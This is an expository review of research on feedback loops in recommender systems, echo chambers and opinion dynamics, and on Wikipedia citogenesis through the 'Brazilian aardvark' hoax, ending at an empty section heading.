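| System | What it shows | Drift with a fixed pool of 100 | Pool grows to 600 in 10,000 steps | Pool grows to 50,100 in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Items whose interest a click raises most | Fastest | Continues | Continues |
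| Oracle | Items the user likes most at that moment | Second | Continues | Continues |
| Thompson sampling | Items with the highest click rates, each drawn at random from a range that fits past clicks | Third | Continues | Stops |
| Upper confidence bound | Items with high click rates, with a bonus for those it has seldom shown | Fourth | Almost stops | Stops |
| Random | Any items | Slowest | Stops | Stops |

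A more accurate system speeds up the drift because it shows the items the user is most likely to click on. Each click raises the user's interest in an item, which keeps it at the top of the ranking. The drift is faster still under the Optimal Oracle, which chooses items by how strongly a click reinforces them and also collects the most clicks in the long run. In this model, a platform that maximised engagement perfectly would therefore change its users' tastes as fast as possible. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

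The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items at random to find out how users respond. Whether it helps depends on the amount. Without noise, the Oracle keeps showing the items the user happened to like at the start, some of which reinforce slowly. A little noise in the ranking lets in other items, and those that reinforce quickly rise to the top and stay there, so the drift speeds up. With more noise, the Oracle spreads its recommendations across the whole pool, and the drift slows down again.

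Even random choice can't prevent the drift if the pool is fixed, because every item keeps coming back. The system has to limit how many times a user sees each item, and that requires new items. If it shows five items per step and none more than 100 times, it needs at least one new item every 20 steps for as long as it runs. A pool that grows ever more slowly can't supply enough. The random system seemed to stop the drift with only 600 items, but each item would still have returned indefinitely, though less and less often, and the run was too short to show the effect.

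New items also make no difference unless the system shows them. The drift continued under both oracles no matter how fast the pool grew. The upper-confidence-bound system did much better because it shows every new item once before returning to the old ones.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, found that the drift is also limited, even with a fixed pool, if users sometimes lose interest in something altogether, perhaps because they have had enough or because something else has come up. Random fluctuations in a user's mood do not stop the drift. Suppose interest changes by 0.005 per showing on average, and the user has a 1% chance of losing interest completely at each step. Average interest then stays below about 0.5, at which the user clicks 62% of the time. If the chance is only 0.1%, the limit is about 5, at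 which the user clicks 99% of the time. These losses of interest can be rare but have to keep happening, like the outside data point that Jangjoo and colleagues add to each round of retraining.

### Narrower behaviour with unchanged tastes

Behaviour can narrow even if tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, who each chose one item per step from a ranked list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to them about six times as much.

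Four of the rankings used methods found on real platforms. One went by overall popularity, one matched items' attributes to each user's profile, one relied on the choices of the user's friends, and one used matrix factorisation to infer hidden dimensions of taste from everybody's choices. Chaney's team compared them with a random ranking and an ideal one based on users' true preferences. They paired each user with the most similar other user and counted the items both had chosen. Similar people should choose some of the same things, so the overlap under the ideal ranking served as the benchmark.

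When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained at every step, similarity rose above the ideal level and kept rising, but users did not get items they liked better. This happened with all four realistic rankings. The users who benefited least from the system were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. A system that describes everyone along a few dimensions will fit people with unusual tastes worst.

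The retrained systems kept all their earlier data. Doing so kept the error of language models bounded in experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but it did not prevent the narrowing here. Except for those from the first ten steps, the old clicks were responses to earlier recommendations, so keeping them also preserved the earlier bias.

Chaney and colleagues had some early success with weighting clicks to correct for what the system showed. For example, 50 of the 1,000 people who saw one song might click on it, while two of the ten who saw another do. The first song has more clicks, but the second has a higher click rate, 20% against 5%. Weighting each click by how unlikely the user was to see the item removes the first song's advantage, although a rate based on ten people is very uncertain. In a preliminary test with retraining, weighting made users less alike and gave them items they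 liked better. Weighting requires a record of what the system showed as well as what people clicked on.

Developers often test a new recommender on old clicks that they left out of its training data. If an earlier recommender influenced those clicks and the test doesn't correct for that influence, it favours systems that resemble the earlier one.

How much narrowing occurs depends on the algorithm and the market. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, which started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient of Amazon demand, which runs from 0 (all items sell equally) to 1 (maximum inequality), from 0.71 when users ignored it to 0.95 when they relied on it entirely. When users followed it 80% of the time instead of 20%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while those of an electrical outlet fell by 86%. On Last.fm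 the effects were much milder, and niche music gained new listeners from an algorithm that recommends items similar to those a user already has.

The variety of items each simulated person chose fell over time even when nobody followed recommendations, so a similar fall after someone joins a real platform does not by itself show that the recommender caused it.

### Eight charts from the same songs

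In a simulation, the programmer decides how strongly people follow a ranking. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), measured how strongly 14,341 real people did so, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters divided the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero.

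In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group whose members chose independently. The hits also varied from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. When quality was measured by popularity in the independent group, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

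Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions. The second time, participants who could see the download counts got a list ranked by downloads, in effect a simple popularity recommender, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

Someone who saw only one of these worlds would find clear winners and losers, and might well conclude that the winners were better. A recommender trained on one world's downloads would likewise treat early luck as quality. The experiment involved no retraining, and each person took part only once, so it can't show whether tastes changed. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and many more songs.

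### Viewers' choices and YouTube's

On a real platform, a viewing history mixes what people wanted with what the system offered. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed only recommendations: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

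On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers had chosen. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in a viewer's history. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots watched more of them.

In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing habits of a centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before it. On the homepage, a small share remained after 90 videos.

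These results count against the idea that YouTube pushed its users towards extremes, at least after it changed its algorithm in 2019. However, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. The method also counts the real person's choices as their own preference, even if years of earlier recommendations helped to form those choices. Bots have no tastes that could change, so the experiment leaves out the effect of recommendations on tastes, which Jiang and colleagues modelled.

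An experiment with real users found a stronger role for the algorithm. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, had 2,142 frequent users install a browser extension for a month. For two weeks, some users' extensions played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab, which changed their YouTube viewing history without their watching anything. YouTube then recommended more news to them, and they watched more of it, even after the extension stopped playing the videos. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no observable effect.

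Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations affected what people watched more than their viewing affected later recommendations. This is compatible with the bot study, because people who seek out partisan videos may choose more extreme ones than YouTube would offer, while someone who came for football may watch news simply because it appears on the homepage.

Watching different things doesn't necessarily change what people think. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and tested 8,883 people in sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. Some received recommendations that mostly took the same side as the last video. These recommendations affected what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes to gun control or the minimum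 wage. So short exposure probably doesn't reinforce political opinions much. The experiment can't rule out an effect over years, or on a few susceptible people. Interest in a subject may also change more easily than an opinion about it.

Giving users more control has mixed results. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), people could see and adjust the political leanings that a news recommender had inferred about them. The display helped them notice that they were in a filter bubble. Most ended up with less extreme news, but some chose more extreme news. Many of those who moved to the centre also saw a smaller range of political views, because centrist articles replaced a more varied mix.

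### Better recommendations at Netflix

The largest recent field experiment found broadening rather than narrowing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a test on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released over 60 days.

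The improved system recommended fewer of the biggest hits and more titles of medium popularity, and viewing shifted the same way. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of all titles' squared shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. People watched 0.4% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles, but the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

Aridor and colleagues explain this by the way recommenders handle uncertainty. If a system has little data on a title, it can't predict who would enjoy it and recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm learns more from the same clicks, so it does this less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most, because they have enough viewers for the algorithm to learn from and hits had been taking their place. The least popular titles have too few viewers even for the better algorithm. Rare items fare worst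 because there is too little data about them, as also happens when language models train on samples.

Accuracy sped up the narrowing in Jiang's simulation but spread out viewing at Netflix. Both results can hold because the simulation followed one person's tastes over thousands of steps, while the Netflix figures describe how viewing spread across titles over two months. Each viewer could settle into a narrower niche while total viewing became more even, provided the niches differed. An experiment at Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020) seems to have found this combination. Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that personal recommendations spread listening across more items, and Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that the recommendations reduced the variety in what individuals heard.

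The Netflix result is credible within limits, although all its authors worked for the company. It comes from a real experiment on subscribers, and none of the changes was designed to promote less popular titles. But both groups used an advanced recommender, so the comparison doesn't show what people would watch without one. The catalogue also differed from the closed pool in which interests narrowed fastest, because many titles entered and left it during the test.

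### What creators learn from the ranking

All these studies take the supply of items as given, but over longer periods, creators notice what gets views and make more of it. Chaney and colleagues point out that Amazon and Netflix use data on their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce, so a recommender can change which items exist as well as which ones people see. This need not reduce variety. Aridor and colleagues cite Benner and Waldfogel's finding that medium-budget films have become sustainable to produce as media have gone digital.

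Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, ask when good content can survive if every view earns its creator the same amount. In their model, $m$ creators each make one item per round, and a good item costs more effort than a poor one. Each reader has time for a share $\sigma$ of the items. Passive readers pick at random, while careful readers pay a cost $c_A$ to find the good items first. A good item is worth $b_H$ to the reader and a poor one $b_L$. Creators and readers gradually switch to whichever strategy is doing better in their own group. Good content then disappears, whatever the starting point, if

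$$m\,\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H-b_L) < c_A.$$

The left side is the most a reader can gain by reading carefully. Careful reading helps little when nearly everything is good, because picking at random works almost as well, or when nearly everything is poor, because there is little to find. It helps most when there are just enough good items to fill a careful reader's time. The careful reader then sees only good items, $m\sigma$ of them, while just a share $\sigma$ of a passive reader's items are good. If even this maximum gain is worth less than the effort, readers stop being careful, and creators who do good work get no more views than anyone else.

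With 20 creators and readers who have time for half the items, the left side is five times the difference in value between a good item and a poor one. If that difference is 1 and careful reading costs 10, good content disappears. If the difference is 3 and careful reading costs 2, it can survive. With the other values that Chujyo and colleagues chose for this second case, including 100 readers, the model settles at 93% good items, although fewer than 4% of readers are careful. A few careful readers can be enough to sustain good content because they view only good items. But even in this second case, good items and careful readers both die out if fewer than 7% of items are good and fewer than 3.7% of readers are careful at the start.

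The condition for good content to survive does not include the payment per view, so raising the payment can't save good content once careful reading has stopped being worthwhile. When the condition holds, the payment affects how much good content there is. Chujyo and colleagues call the disappearance of good content "collapse", but its cause differs from that of model collapse. Creators stop making good items because it doesn't pay, not because information is lost in copying or because they no longer know how. A single large batch of good items would not help for long, since the model returns to the same state from any starting point.

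Chujyo and colleagues have not yet tested their simple model against data. It treats all readers as alike, allows only two levels of quality, and includes no recommender. A recommender could reduce $c_A$ by searching on readers' behalf, which is one of the remedies that Chujyo and colleagues suggest. But it won't reduce $c_A$ if it ranks by clicks and poor items attract as many clicks as good ones.

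They also suggest, tentatively, that generative AI could raise $c_A$ by flooding platforms with material that readers have to sort through. In their formula, having more items does no harm by itself. If a reader has time for a fixed number of items, $K$, the left side becomes $K(1-K/m)(b_H-b_L)$, which grows slightly as $m$ increases. The extra material does harm only if it makes good items harder to recognise, for instance because poor ones now look just as polished.

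## Echo chambers among people

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that most writing about online politics confuses epistemic bubbles, where relevant voices are missing, with echo chambers, where members have learned to distrust everyone outside. Members of an echo chamber can therefore hear opposing voices every day without changing their minds. A recommender system can keep a newspaper out of someone's feed, but that alone gives the person no reason to distrust it.

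### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Bubbles can form without anyone intending it. People choose their Facebook friends because they like them, and then rely on them for news too. Nguyen imagines a network consisting only of professors of aesthetics. Each is reliable, and together they report every development in the New York art world, but they might never mention that the country is sliding into fascism.

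A bubble also makes people too confident. Agreement between independent witnesses is good evidence, but a second copy of the same newspaper adds nothing to the first. Selection can make agreement worthless as evidence even if nobody copies anybody. Someone who picks advisers for their belief in the Paleo diet will find that they all recommend it, however good or bad the diet is.

New information can break a bubble. In an example from the Blog of the APA, a Bostonian who thinks Dunkin' is the world's most popular coffee chain looks up the figures, finds that Starbucks is far bigger, and changes his mind. If he were in an echo chamber, he might take the figures as proof that a Starbucks cult was out to destroy Dunkin'.

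Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community with a large gap in trust between members and non-members. It discredits outsiders, gives insiders extra credibility, and requires members to share certain core beliefs, including beliefs that justify the gap. This creates a feedback loop in which trusted insiders say that outsiders lie, so members stop listening to them, and then nobody is left to correct the insiders.

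Many echo chambers also prepare their members for disagreement. A leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's claims, so the denials don't surprise members. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential preemption." Nguyen adds that a correct prediction gives followers some reason to trust the leader more. How strong that reason is depends on what they think outsiders would say if the leader were wrong.

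Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower gives the leader's claim a 50% chance of being true. She expects an outsider to deny it with a probability of 99% if it is true and 66% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each denial multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.99/0.66, or 1.5, so five denials that she considers independent raise her confidence to 88%. If she realised that outsiders would deny a false claim just as often as a true one, her confidence would stay at 50%. Preemption is therefore enough to make contrary testimony useless, but she treats that testimony as confirmation only if she also wrongly believes that outsiders are less likely to deny a false claim.

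Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory from an online forum whose members believed that a pizza restaurant hid a child-trafficking ring. One member, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The forum's members concluded that he was a paid actor.

Members of an echo chamber need not be lazy or stupid. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in one who eagerly seeks out new sources and checks each against what trusted people have said. The teenager would have reached different conclusions if the same evidence had come in a different order. Distrust can also be justified. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, for example, had good reason to distrust most people.

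Nguyen proposes a "social epistemic reboot" as a way out, in which a person suspends all existing beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and starts again by giving every source the same tentative trust. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed Black from childhood to lead the movement. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson invited Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly won Black's trust. Black left the movement and spent years building a new worldview.

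### From collapsed models to closed communities

Basl and Leshem find "striking similarities" between echo chambers and model collapse. They argue that in both, corrupted input damages the rules for handling later input. A learning algorithm treats its training data as true, so the patterns it learns include any errors in the data. A person who is certain of something can do much the same. If the Bostonian won't give up his belief about Dunkin', he has to conclude that every source that contradicts it is unreliable.

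The comparison fits what a model contains better than how it learns. Every generation of OPT-125m in the collapse experiments learned by the same procedure, and only the weights got worse. A collapsed model trained on human text raises the probability of the words in that text, whoever wrote them, whereas a member of an echo chamber discounts a statement because an outsider made it. Ordinary model collapse is therefore closer to an epistemic bubble, because it removes information but leaves the model able to relearn it. Basl and Leshem themselves think the corruption probably takes different forms in models and people.

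A model that selects its own training text resembles an echo chamber more closely. Le's filter kept only the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, so what the model had already lost determined what its successors could learn. If a developer also put fresh human text through this filter, it would probably discard much of what could repair the loss. Even so, the filter rejects sentences because they are unfamiliar, regardless of who wrote them.

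Basl and Leshem's second suggestion is that bubbles may be "ephemeral rather than fragile". A bubble might soon turn into something worse, before new information bursts it, because one-sided information weakens the habits people need for judging new information. Nguyen's account suggests how this might happen, since unearned agreement raises confidence and, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly points out, people examine arguments against their beliefs more harshly than arguments in favour.

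Research on models only weakly supports this idea. Le's models that inherited weights kept outputting people's former cities after fresh text had given the new ones, so old learning can interfere with new learning. But this interference does not involve distrust of whoever supplied the new text. Testing the idea on people would mean following readers whose news sources narrow and checking whether their trust in other sources falls afterwards.

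Basl and Leshem also hope that measuring how much bad data a model can tolerate will be a first step towards measuring how much polluted information people can tolerate. But even for models there is no single figure, because the tolerable amount depends on the definition of collapse, the type of model and whether the developer keeps old data. For people it also depends on trust, because they may ignore a fact from a source they distrust, or take it as evidence for the opposite.

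Finally, Basl and Leshem suggest that if a collapsed model is very hard to repair without retraining it from scratch, people in echo chambers may need a reboot as well. Developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage, but someone who grew up in an echo chamber has no undamaged earlier self to return to. Black's story also suggests that trust in one outsider came before the change of beliefs, whereas a model needs no trust to learn from new data. Basl and Leshem's other remedy, filtering out or labelling bad information, also runs into the problem of trust, since a label works only on readers who trust whoever wrote it.

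Basl and Leshem use model collapse as a source of hypotheses about people, without claiming that "people are just large language models". The analogy is more useful for bubbles than for echo chambers, because echo chambers involve distrust, which has no obvious counterpart in model training.

### When people copy or average opinions

If trust is left out, part of the mathematics of model collapse applies almost unchanged to people's opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field in which researchers often start from the voter model. In its basic form, each person occasionally copies the opinion of someone else chosen at random. If everyone can copy everyone, opinions behave like the faces of the reweighted die, and chance eventually leaves only one opinion.

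A few people who never change their minds can prevent this loss of variety. Starnini and colleagues describe work by Mobilia and others on a population with two opinions and equal numbers of stubborn supporters on each side. How far public opinion swings depends on how many stubborn people there are, but not on how many other voters there are. With twelve stubborn people on each side, support for either opinion varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. The outside data point of Jangjoo and colleagues likewise works regardless of sample size. Stubborn people keep opinions varied but not necessarily accurate, since they can all be wrong.

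In practice people don't copy at random, and they tend to ignore views that are too far from their own. Bounded-confidence models include this tendency. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, give each person $i$ an opinion $x_i$ between −1 and 1. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the average opinion of the posts the person sees that differ from $x_i$ by less than a limit $\epsilon$. Then

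$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,[\,\bar{x}_i(t) - x_i(t)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly people change their minds. If no post falls within the limit, the opinion stays the same.

Suppose six people with opinions −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 all read one another's posts. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.45, as in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5. In the first round, the person at −0.9 is influenced only by the person at −0.6 and moves halfway there, to −0.75. The person at −0.3 is also influenced only by the person at −0.6 and moves to −0.45. The person at −0.6 is influenced equally by one neighbour on each side and doesn't move. The same happens in mirror image among the three people with positive opinions.

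| Round | Left-hand group | Range within each group | Gap between the nearest members of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90, −0.60, −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.75, −0.60, −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.64, −0.60, −0.56 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
| 3 | −0.61, −0.60, −0.59 | 0.02 | 1.18 |

Members of each group come to agree with one another, while the two groups' averages stay 1.2 apart. Nobody has become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start, but no moderates remain. The split comes from which posts people ignore, since everyone still sees every post.

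If a seventh person joins at 0 and listens to both moderates, and both moderates listen to that person, the two groups slowly move towards the centre. After 15 rounds, all seven opinions are within 0.01 of 0. So in this small example, one person's presence determines whether the groups stay divided or reach complete agreement, and a feed that hid that person's posts would make the division permanent.

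Averaging can't make a group more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. Models in which whole groups move further apart need another rule, such as one that makes people move away from views they dislike.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 500 people who could repost and could replace an account they disagreed with by a recommended one they agreed with. When the recommender matched people with similar opinions, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. Polarisation came later but ended up stronger. When the recommender suggested accounts with shared contacts, opinions usually divided before the network did. Reposting spread posts beyond an author's followers but magnified small differences of opinion.

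These results come from simulations of people. In *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) warn that such models are often not tested against data on real behaviour.

### Changing the feeds of real users

In 2020, academics and Meta employees measured what American adults saw on Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Only 6.9% of the median user's feed was about politics, so most of what they saw from like-minded sources was about other things.

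The team then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers from late September to late December, which included the presidential election. For a random half of them, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%.

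Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included hostility towards the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People shown fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they did see.

This is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months doesn't make people more moderate. It is weaker evidence of how they came to hold their views, since most had used Facebook for years. For ethical reasons, the team didn't test whether more like-minded content would make people more extreme. The experiment also changed whose posts people saw far more than the tone of those posts, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the total.

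*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with hostile political posts on X. A language model scored posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension rearranged the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants for a week, either moving flagged posts down or adding more.

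Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment, so some of the effects were probably brief.

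Two differences could explain why this experiment found an effect when the Facebook one didn't. Politics and social issues made up about a third of what the X users saw, partly because the team excluded people whose feeds had very little of either. The intervention also removed most of the hostile posts, which had been about a tenth of the feed, and a feed full of like-minded sources isn't necessarily hostile.

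Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm as X had built it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 users to seven weeks of either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which mainly shows the latest posts from accounts a person follows. Because they knew which feed each person had used before, they could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

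Switching it on made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, users were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow those activists. These follows remain when the algorithm is turned off. In a chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people the team had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. This could explain why an earlier experiment that moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological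 feed found no change in their attitudes. Old clicks have a similar lasting influence in recommender systems.

The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the team couldn't measure. The experiment is good evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show an echo chamber. The algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents. Average opinion moved in one direction, and the two sides did not become more hostile to each other.

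### Why the counts disagree

Whether researchers find that echo chambers are common depends partly on what they measure. Some study networks (who follows whom, and whose posts they like or share), some study exposure (what appears on people's screens), and others study beliefs.

Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of posts from two political sides, and the user likes 10% of the posts from one side and 1% of those from the other. Then 91% of the user's likes go to the first side. A researcher who has data only on likes would report an echo chamber, even though the feed is balanced.

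Reviews confirm that a study's method affects whether it finds echo chambers. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* reviewed 55 studies and found that all those with clear evidence of echo chambers had used digital traces, the records of people's activity on a platform. According to Di Marco and colleagues, studies that map networks from such traces lack data on what people saw and can't establish causes. Software that records people's browsing captures exposure, but it covers phones poorly and includes only volunteers. In *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 129 studies and found biases linked to region, politics, culture and platform, as well as differences in measurement. *Echo chamber dynamics on social media* (2026) attributes the mixed results partly to the "echo chamber hypothesis" itself, which can't be reduced to one testable claim.

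Studies such as *Dealing with digital misinformation*, which reports finding echo chambers in the likes, comments and shares of Italian and American Facebook users, support the view that they are widespread. The exposure figures of Nyhan and colleagues also offer some support. About a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States, or roughly 48 million people, got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Only about a third of users got a quarter or more of their feed from the other side.

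The opposing view is that closed information diets are rare, or that people mostly choose them. Nguyen cites a study by Nelson and Webster, in which liberals and conservatives visited the same media sites and spent similar amounts of time there. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that heavy viewers of partisan YouTube videos chose more partisan material than the recommender offered. But algorithms can still influence what people choose. The X users who followed conservative activists did so by choice, after the algorithm had shown them those activists' posts.

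Nguyen objects that exposure data can be evidence only against bubbles, because an echo chamber can survive plenty of contact with outsiders and may even benefit from it. This is correct, but it also means evidence of narrow exposure can't establish an echo chamber. Nguyen's claim that American politics contains at least one vast echo chamber relies mainly on a 2008 study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of conservative media, especially the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh.

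Researchers could test trust directly by showing people the same correction, attributed to an insider for some and an outsider for others, and checking whether the outsider's version changed their beliefs less or moved them in the opposite direction. None of the main outcomes in the three feed experiments measured this. The closest was warmth towards the other party, but people can dislike their opponents and still believe what they report.

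## Errors that become their own source, on Wikipedia and beyond

People who trust most sources often check a surprising claim by seeing whether several of them report it. But if those sources all copied the claim from one place, and that place then cites them as proof, the support is circular. This happens often enough on Wikipedia to have a name, "citogenesis", from a 2011 cartoon by Randall Munroe.

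It usually takes three people for an error to become its own source on Wikipedia. Someone adds a claim to an article without giving a source. A journalist in a hurry finds the claim there and prints it without saying where it came from. Later, a Wikipedia editor notices the unsourced claim and adds a footnote citing the newspaper story. The journalist and the editor may both be acting in good faith, and the editor appears to be following Wikipedia's rules on citing reliable published sources. A reader who checks the footnote will find that a real newspaper did print the claim.

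### The Brazilian aardvark

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, an American relative of the raccoon. He wrote that people also call the coati "a Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up, according to Eric Randall's account in *The New Yorker*, which Walsh (2014) quotes in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*. Aardvarks live in Africa and aren't related to coatis. According to Wikipedia's article on the hoax, *Brazilian aardvark*, Breves assumed someone would notice the missing citation and flag the edit for removal.

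Nobody did, and about a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of other websites about coatis. When a coati escaped in the English town of Marlow in February 2013, the *Bucks Free Press* ran the headline "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow" (Wiktionary, *Brazilian aardvark*). The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's own newspaper, lists *The Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and *The Daily Telegraph* among the papers that used the name, along with works from the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. By then an editor could have cited reputable sources for the claim.

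The name stayed in the article for almost six years, until Randall's story appeared in May 2014. People kept using it after it was removed from Wikipedia, and the joke now has its own dictionary entry. Nicknames are unusual among errors because enough repetition can make them real, whereas repeating that a coati is an aardvark would not make it true.

Cases like this are a biased sample, because newspapers rarely cover an invented nickname that an editor deleted within the hour. We therefore can't tell from the famous hoaxes how often citogenesis succeeds.

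### One source counted three times

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much confidence self-reference can create. Suppose that a reader of the unsourced sentence gives the nickname a 20% chance of being genuine. Suppose also that a newspaper looking into the matter for itself would print the name with a probability of 80% if it were genuine and 20% if it weren't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so after $k$ reports

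$$\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{invented})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 4^{k}.$$

If a reader thinks a name on Wikipedia has a 20% chance of being genuine, three independent newspaper reports would raise that probability to 94%, or odds of 16 to 1. But if all three newspapers copied the name from Wikipedia, they would have printed it whether or not it was genuine, so the probability should stay at 20%.

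Occasional checking doesn't help much. If each newspaper checks the claim one time in ten and otherwise copies, a report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. Three such reports raise the probability from 20% to 23%. Readers can't tell from the text which reports were checked and which were copied.

### Faithful copies of a false claim

Model collapse destroys rare material that was true. The erroneous name "Brazilian aardvark" was also rare, appearing on a single web page in July 2008, but it spread. Newspapers copied it word for word, so no information was lost, and the name gained authority as it was repeated.

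Random copying would hardly ever produce this result. If names spread like the faces of the reweighted die, one found on a single page in 10,000 would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of displacing all the others. The aardvark name had much better odds because writers don't pick sources at random. They go to Wikipedia first, and every respectable publication that repeats a claim makes it look safer to the next writer. The name also had no competing claims to overcome, since hardly anyone publishes statements about what coatis are not called.

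This difference affects the remedies. Keeping old data limits model collapse, but an archive that keeps everything also keeps errors, such as the coati's invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark". New data help only if they bear on the particular claim. A zoologist could record a thousand new observations of coatis without learning that nobody in Brazil had ever used the nickname.

### Small Wikipedias and machine translation

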